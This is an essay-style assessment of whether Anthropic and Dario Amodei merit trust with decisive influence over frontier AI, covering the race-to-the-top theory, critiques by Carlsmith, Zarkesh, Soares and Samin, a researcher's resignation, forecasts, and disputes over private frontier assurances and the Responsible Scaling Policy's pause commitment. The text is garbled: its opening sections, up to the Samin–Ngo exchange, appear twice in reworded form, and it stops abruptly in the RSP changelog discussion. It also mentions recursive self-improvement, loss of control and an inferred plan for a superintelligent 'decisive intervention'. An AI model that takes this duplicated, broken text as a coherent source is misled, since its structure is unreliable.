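# Should Anthropic and Dario Amodei be trusted with decisive influence over frontier AI?

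## What Anthropic is and how opinion of it divided

Anthropic is an American company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, led the group. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, as several former employees remember it, the seven founded the company because they thought OpenAI's leaders took AI safety too lightly and did not deserve trust with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

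Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profit. It employs more than 5,000 people. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at that day's close. Within ten days its value had fallen towards $1 trillion.

A company with decisive influence over frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that build them, could set how fast new models arrive and which safeguards count as normal. It could also shape political matters such as what the law demands of developers and how the United States deals with China over AI. These models are heading towards what Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls "powerful AI". Among other things, such a system could complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, with more skill than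 the most able people. If it can also do AI research, it can help build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whoever achieves this first might keep extending their lead over everyone else, and the character of a few executives would then matter a great deal.

### The race to the top

Amodei justifies running such a company with a theory he calls the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the premise that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests, and the risk that people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can inspect its workings. A careful company can therefore make its own models safer, but that alone would not make other companies' models safer,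 so Amodei's theory also requires ways for good practice to spread.

Amodei names several channels of influence. Rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry, and the company can argue directly for suitable laws. He describes recruitment in the most detail. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. For Amodei's argument to succeed, these channels must together bring the total risk from AI below what it would have been had Anthropic never existed.

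The recruitment story rests on Amodei's word, and he tells it about an unnamed "practice X". Still, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and stern critique on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But a rival will adopt a safeguard for this reason only if the recruits it gains are worth more to it than what it gives up. Recruits are hardly worth a six-month delay in the middle of a race, so competition for them looks least likely to produce the slowdown that critics most want. Amodei's own proposals are consistent with this, since he now asks for legislation to set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier generally.

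Amodei also concedes what he calls a real tension. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but it "also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly for six years, that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

### Whether the safety work repays the acceleration

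A more guarded defence comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was about to join the company to help design Claude's character. He argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as setting good industry practice for evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting appropriate regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the company's marginal part in speeding up the race. He feels worse when he pictures the field without Anthropic than with it.

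Carlsmith's defence comes with major concessions. He puts a double-digit probability on this technology destroying humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important part in that. He writes that a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with current knowledge. He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He also had a personal stake, since he was about to become a paid employee of Anthropic. He had shown the post to the company's communications staff, although he wrote only for himself.

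A year later, a former employee came to the opposite conclusion in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers, who train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also argues that the company's hawkish view of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation with either.

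The third route is the race to the top in reverse. If rivals copy what Anthropic does well because talent and customers reward it, they will also copy its research priorities for the same reasons.

Whether Anthropic's safety gains outweigh the harm from acceleration depends on how much of that acceleration was "marginal", meaning that it would not have happened without the company. If OpenAI and Google would have raced almost as fast with no third competitor, Anthropic has added little harm, and modest safety gains outweigh it. If its coding products and its talk of self-improving AI changed their plans, the gains would have to be very large. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and neither writer offers an estimate in months. The comparison also depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3,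 the models from which ChatGPT descends, and he might have driven OpenAI faster had he stayed.

Defenders therefore rely heavily on the claim that Anthropic's rivals are worse. Zarkesh thinks this reliance gives the company a standing motive to believe the claim, because the more charitably its staff regard OpenAI, the harder they find it to justify their own speed on safety grounds. That is a reason to check the belief, but it does not make it false. Even CA23 lists as one point in Anthropic's favour that its models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's do.

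The critique by CA23 also attributes to Anthropic a plan that differs from the race to the top. Under this plan, Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to use its lead for alignment research (the work of making AI pursue what people intend), and then go on to build superintelligence and use it for some decisive intervention in the world. CA23 infers this plan from Anthropic's conduct, and it does not appear in Amodei's account of his strategy. The critique still raises a practical problem for anyone who defends the lead as a source of extra time, because CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would allow very little research.

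In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares argues from the company's own beliefs. Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The post appeared on 19 November 2026, the day that trading began. He observes that AI leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop the race but can take part in it more safely than their competitors. Soares has no confident view on whether that excuse succeeds. He argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that force the choice, and that Anthropic falls short of this standard.

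Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology* about Amodei's earlier essay. He read Amodei as warning of catastrophe while affirming the race and ruling out most remedies that would require sacrifice. By late November Amodei had a better answer to this complaint. Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next frontier training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and taking in outside evaluators, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. These steps involved some sacrifice, and they are attempts to change the circumstances. Anthropic has not done everything in its power, but hardly any institution would meet that standard. The useful version of Soares's question is whether the company's effort is in proportion to the danger its leaders describe.

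### Are the warnings sincere?

Anyone who asks that question assumes that the leaders mean what they say. Many people suspect that they do not, and that their talk of catastrophe is advertising because it implies that their product is very powerful. Forecasts with dates are one way to check whether the leaders are sincere.

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. Six months later, this was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a narrower claim and comes from an insider. In May 2025 he warned, as Axios paraphrased him, that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In May 2026, the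 early end of that range, unemployment was still far below 10%. The forecast remains open until May 2030.

The record suggests that Amodei expects things to happen sooner than they do. It is much weaker evidence about his sincerity, because an honest enthusiast and a salesman would err in the same direction. Better evidence comes from people who had something to lose by agreeing with him, and the best known of them is Jacob Coxon.

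Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned in a post on X on 8 September 2026, after three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his verdict on both employers: "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood it well and were "locked in a race to get there first". He insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt.

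His position gave this some weight. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by talking up the company's value. This was a costly signal, an act that is evidence of good intent because someone without that intent would not do it. The signal was imperfect because he still held shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about pressure to do so later, and about what sometimes looked to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, much the same thing Zarkesh would describe in November.

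Two current employees then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Researchers outside Anthropic also see a risk. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

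Zarkesh is probably the most telling witness on Amodei himself, having left Anthropic partly from doubt that the world was better off with the company in it, yet remaining confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". The warning of existential risk in the company's share prospectus is weaker evidence, since firms have legal reasons to disclose every danger they can think of.

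In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei talked about Coxon instead, insisting that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic (Coxon denied this almost at once), and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone exaggerating the danger to create hype would surely have said yes, so the exchange is evidence against that charge. It supports a different charge, that the public hears a milder version than colleagues do. Amodei could reply that he has always thought the risk small *if* developers choose well, but Hubinger's figure is still hard to reconcile with "not all that high".

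### From allies to opponents, 2021 to 2026

For most of its history, Anthropic was on friendly terms with the people most worried about AI. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many EA members prioritize risks from AI. Anthropic's early money came from similar circles. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both large donors to work on AI risk, invested at the start, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

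By 2025 Anthropic's leaders were putting some distance between themselves and the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. Some readers on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, thought these statements were not fully candid. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic in January 2025.

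On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published a long post on both forums accusing Anthropic's leaders of going back on assurances, weakening the company's safety policy and lobbying against strong regulation. He argued that staff should stop giving them the benefit of the doubt. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, replied that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard. He said that leaders sometimes change their minds, and that critics should say which norm a company has broken and how other companies compare. Samin answered that a blunt verdict can still be true. Ngo's demand seems fair to me for any such verdict, because a company may do better than OpenAI and still fall short of what it promised.

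## What Anthropic is and how opinion of it divided

Anthropic is an American company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees recall that the seven started the company because they thought OpenAI's leaders took AI safety too lightly and should not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some also mention personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

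Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profit. It employs more than 5,000 people. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day's closing price valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, but within ten days its value had fallen towards $1 trillion.

A company with decisive influence over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the companies that build them, could set how fast new models arrive and which safeguards count as normal. It could also shape AI policy, including what the law requires of developers and how the United States deals with China. The models are heading towards what Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls powerful AI. Among other things, such a system would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, with more skill than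 the most capable people. If it can do AI research, it can help build its own successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Whoever gets there first might pull ahead of everyone else, and the character of a few executives would then matter a great deal.

### The race to the top

Amodei justifies running such a company by a theory he calls the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the claim that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can inspect its workings. A careful company can therefore make its own models safer, but that alone would not make other developers' models safer, so Amodei's argument also requires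 ways for good practice to spread.

Amodei names several ways Anthropic can reduce the total risk from AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes. Its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry, and it can argue directly for suitable laws. He describes recruitment in the most detail. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Amodei's case depends on these effects making the total risk lower than it would have been had Anthropic never existed.

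The recruitment story rests on Amodei's word, and he doesn't name the practice involved, calling it only "practice X". Still, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and stern critique on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, accepts part of the story. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A rival will adopt a safeguard if it gains more from the recruits this attracts than it loses by adopting the safeguard. Recruits would hardly make up for a six-month delay in the middle of a race, so competition for them seems least likely to produce what critics most want, a slowdown. Amodei's own proposals fit this reading, since he now asks for legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development generally.

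Amodei also concedes what he calls a real tension. A leading company pulls the others upward more strongly, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years but has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports its strategy.

### Whether the safety work repays the acceleration

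A more guarded defence comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he was about to join the company to help design Claude's character. He argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as setting good industry practice for evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting appropriate regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs the company's marginal part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic.

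Carlsmith defends Anthropic but also makes striking concessions. He puts a double-digit probability on this technology destroying humanity's future, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He writes that a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with present knowledge. He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He also had a personal stake, since he was about to start a paid job at the company. He had shown the post to its communications staff, though he was speaking only for himself.

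A former employee came to the opposite conclusion a year later. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers stronger models whose outputs they could use to train their own, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also argues that the company's hawkish view of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation with either.

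The pressure on OpenAI and Google is the race to the top in reverse. If rivals copy what Anthropic does well because talent and customers reward it, they will copy its research priorities for the same reasons.

Whether Anthropic's safety gains outweigh the harm from acceleration depends on how much it has sped up AI development beyond what would have happened anyway. Modest gains would be enough if OpenAI and Google would have raced almost as fast without it, but the gains would have to be very large if its products and its pursuit of self-improving AI changed those companies' plans. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and neither writer estimates the acceleration in months. The answer also depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT, and he might have made OpenAI move faster if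 he had stayed.

Defenders therefore rely heavily on the claim that Anthropic's rivals are worse. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a constant motive to believe the claim, because its staff find it harder to justify their own speed on safety grounds the better they think of OpenAI. That motive is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. Even CA23 lists, among the points in Anthropic's favour, that its models show less everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's.

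CA23 also attributes to Anthropic a plan that differs from the race to the top. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to use its lead for alignment research (the work of making AI pursue what people intend), then go on to superintelligence and gamble on a decisive intervention. This is an inference from Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei describes his strategy quite differently. But it points to a practical problem for anyone who defends the lead because it provides extra time. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would allow very little research.

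Nate Soares criticizes Anthropic on the basis of the company's own beliefs. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. His LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) appeared on 19 November 2026, the day trading began. He notes that AI leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares has no confident view on whether that excuse succeeds. But he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that force the choice, and that Anthropic falls short of that standard.

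The blogger Mowshowitz made a related complaint about Amodei's earlier essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei had warned of catastrophe but, as Mowshowitz read him, affirmed the race and ruled out most remedies that required sacrifice. By late November Amodei had a better answer. Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next frontier training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety and taking in outside evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. These steps required some sacrifice and were attempts to change the circumstances. The company has not done everything in its power, but hardly any institution would pass that test. It is more useful to ask whether its effort is in proportion to the danger its leaders describe.

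### Are the warnings sincere?

All this assumes that the leaders mean what they say. Many people suspect that they do not, and that their talk of catastrophe is advertising because it implies that their product is very powerful. Forecasts with dates are one way to check whether they are sincere.

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. Six months later, this was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a narrower claim and comes from an insider. In May 2025 he warned, in Axios's paraphrase, that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was nowhere near that level in May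 2026, but the five-year limit is May 2030, so the forecast could still come true.

The two forecasts suggest that Amodei expects things to happen sooner than they do. They are much weaker evidence about his sincerity, because an honest enthusiast and a salesman would both err in that direction. Better evidence comes from people who had something to lose by speaking, the best known of whom is Jacob Coxon.

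Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned in a post on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well and were "locked in a race to get there first". He insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt.

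His position gave this some weight. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by talking up its value. This was a costly signal, which is evidence of good intent because someone without that intent would not have given up the shares. The signal was imperfect because he still held shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the pressure to do so later. He was also worried by what sometimes looked to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh would describe much the same thing in November.

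Two current employees then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as writing that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that employees' concern increased with seniority. The fear extends beyond one firm's publicity. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

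The most telling testimony about Amodei himself probably comes from Zarkesh, who left Anthropic partly out of doubt that the world was better off for its existence but remains confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". The company's share prospectus warns of existential risk, but this is weaker evidence because firms have legal reasons to disclose every danger they can think of.

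In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned instead to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost at once. The closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone trying to stir up fear would surely have said yes, so the exchange is evidence against the charge of hype. It supports a different charge, that the public hears a milder version of the risk than colleagues do. Amodei could reply that he thinks the risk is small *if* developers choose well, as he wrote in November, but Hubinger's figure is still hard to reconcile with "not all that high".

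### From allies to opponents, 2021 to 2026

For most of its history, Anthropic had the support of the people most worried about AI. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many EA members prioritize risks from AI. Anthropic's early funding came from similar sources. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both large donors to work on AI risk, invested early, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

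By 2025 the company's leaders were distancing themselves somewhat from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with it and thought it "a bit of an outdated term", while Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was not a theme of the organisation. One writer on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, called this less than candid. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that January.

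On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published a long critique of Anthropic. He argued that its leaders had broken assurances, weakened its safety policy and lobbied against strong regulation, and that staff should treat it like any other frontier developer. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, replied that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard. He said that leaders sometimes change their minds, and that critics should say which norm a company has broken and how other companies compare. Samin answered that a blunt verdict can still be true. Ngo's request for a standard is reasonable regardless of his shares, because a company may do better than OpenAI and still fall short of its own promises.

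In 2026 the dispute reached a much larger audience. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and Coxon's post in September drew over 115 million views. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. He traced much of the disagreement to how hard people think the problem is. In his account, Anthropic looks good if competence and care are enough to solve it, but the outlook is grim whoever leads if the problem is much harder than that.

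Critics broke openly with Anthropic at the time of the share sale. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, gathered signatures for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which charges that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signers also accuse the company of using a reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's warnings are on record, and Zarkesh confirms from inside the company that it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The claim that it races to be first is harder to reconcile with its delayed training run and its call for legal speed limits.

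The signers are a varied group. They include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark, Soares, Samin and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and advocates faster AI development, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, whose interests differ from Anthropic's. This variety makes it hard to attribute the distrust to one ideology, but it also means the signers would agree on very little about what should replace Anthropic at the frontier.

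Posts and signatures show that opinion has shifted, but they don't measure it, because they come only from people who felt strongly enough to write or sign. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed", but his remark doesn't measure wider opinion either. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety first.

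On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also signed the statement. For people who want a halt, whether one developer is more careful than another is beside the point, because a ban on everyone would remove the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. Carlsmith accepts this in principle, but Amodei rejects it. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He says the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

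Scholars of AI ethics criticize the company for a different reason. They object that talk of extinction draws money and lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already does, such as those to workers and artists, and flatters the people who offer to prevent the catastrophe. Some add that a developer that can't keep its current products from hurting people has given no reason to trust it with more powerful ones. Émile Torres, a philosopher and journalist who campaigns against the cluster of beliefs that includes effective altruism, signed the statement, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence. Whether Amodei means his warnings hardly matters to these critics, because they object to the preoccupation with future catastrophe even when it is sincere.

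## Promises about the frontier, pausing and departing staff

A company's own promises are the kind of standard that Ngo asked Samin for, and Samin accuses Anthropic of going back on several. There is least evidence for the oldest, a private assurance about the frontier, and most for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy that links what Anthropic's models can do to the safeguards it must have.

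### Did Amodei promise not to advance the frontier?

In its early years Anthropic argued that safety research needed large, modern models, and acknowledged that building them could speed up everyone else. At first it acted on that worry. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It wrote in a blog post that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities".

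Some people heard firmer assurances in private. Moskovitz, the early investor, came away from Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the EA Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a late October 2022 conversation with Amodei in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*. Gwern understood that Anthropic planned to train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but "only release access to second-best models", and wait for a competitor to move first. Samin adds that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Other LessWrong users said they had heard the same from employees, whom they declined to name.

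When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that the largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". It also described being at the frontier of AI development as "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes". People who had believed in the earlier policy found no explanation of what had happened to it.

The evidence that Claude 3 advanced the frontier is weaker than the announcement suggests. Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. Participants in the thread compiled the scores of a newer GPT-4 and found that it beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Opus looked strongest on a test of graduate-level reasoning that nobody had yet given to the newer model. One user at first denied that Claude 3 moved the frontier substantially, but after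 using it for a day's work concluded that it moved the frontier "at least a little". Any breach in March 2024 was small, but Samin points out that new Claude models now routinely advance the frontier.

A commenter on Samin's post listed the possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have mistaken an intention for a commitment, or Amodei may have expressed himself badly. He may have meant it and later changed his mind, or he may have chosen words that would reassure an important backer without binding the company. The commenter also allowed that Amodei may have simply lied, or deceived himself.

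Hubinger's recollection favours the first explanation. He wrote in the 2024 thread that when he tried to understand Anthropic's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. The strategy struck him as "more amorphous than that", and more about thinking carefully about releases. Moskovitz's statement is also no longer public, and nobody in the thread established when his conversation took place. Still, wishful thinking alone doesn't explain very well why two very different listeners took away nearly the same rule, or why Gwern also remembered the reasoning behind it.

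Anthropic may have changed its mind. One participant suggested that the company had meant to stay at the frontier without pushing it until ChatGPT intensified the competition. The timing is consistent with this, since Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT came out. If so, Amodei was honest in 2022, but the company's later silence still needs explaining.

Those who suspect deliberate ambiguity point to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics asked how this fit with a plan never to get meaningfully ahead. Gwern replied that the two were compatible, because a company can train a model that no newcomer could match and hold back its best version. The critics doubted that investors would put billions into a firm that had promised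 never to sell a better product than its main rival. Gwern countered that a start-up, evidently OpenAI, had raised tens of billions while asking investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Another LessWrong writer defended Anthropic by distinguishing wishes from commitments. People often wish for things they have no plan to bring about, and the writer thought LessWrong's users habitually read statements as firmer than the speaker meant. This is a good answer to complaints about the blog post, but a much weaker one to complaints about the private assurances. As opponents replied, the supposed misunderstanding lasted for years, reached people through several channels and benefited Anthropic, which could have corrected it in a paragraph. In the thread *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defender of the release mostly accepted that senior staff had given people this impression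 but denied that Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments, which is a consistent position.

Together, the accounts make it likely that Amodei left at least two influential people believing that Anthropic had a policy, and that Anthropic then departed from it without saying so. They do not show that he intended to deceive anyone. The race to the top did not force the change either, since Amodei writes in a footnote that it "still works to some extent", though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

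### The original rule on pausing

By 2024, Hubinger wrote, Anthropic had replaced the looser strategy with a written one, under which it would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". The RSP's first version, of September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original sentence, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic also undertook to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training".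 As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Sceptics doubted even then that this amounted to real risk management. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* credited the company with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But they called Anthropic's presentation misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic seemed unlikely to make one. Another commenter pointed out that one of the first steps after a model crossed a danger threshold was to check "whether the evaluation was overly conservative", and that Anthropic had not specified who would decide. People who wanted all frontier development to stop thought such policies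 implied that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling, and that Amodei used them to make a moratorium look extreme.

Outsiders had little way to tell whether Anthropic was complying. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four shortfalls, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to provide the required safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but it responded to these two by loosening the rules. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

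### Changes that Anthropic did and did not announce

Samin's best-documented charge is that Anthropic used that October 2024 revision to drop, without notice, its commitment to plan its finances for a pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes eleven changes made at that time, and this is not among them.

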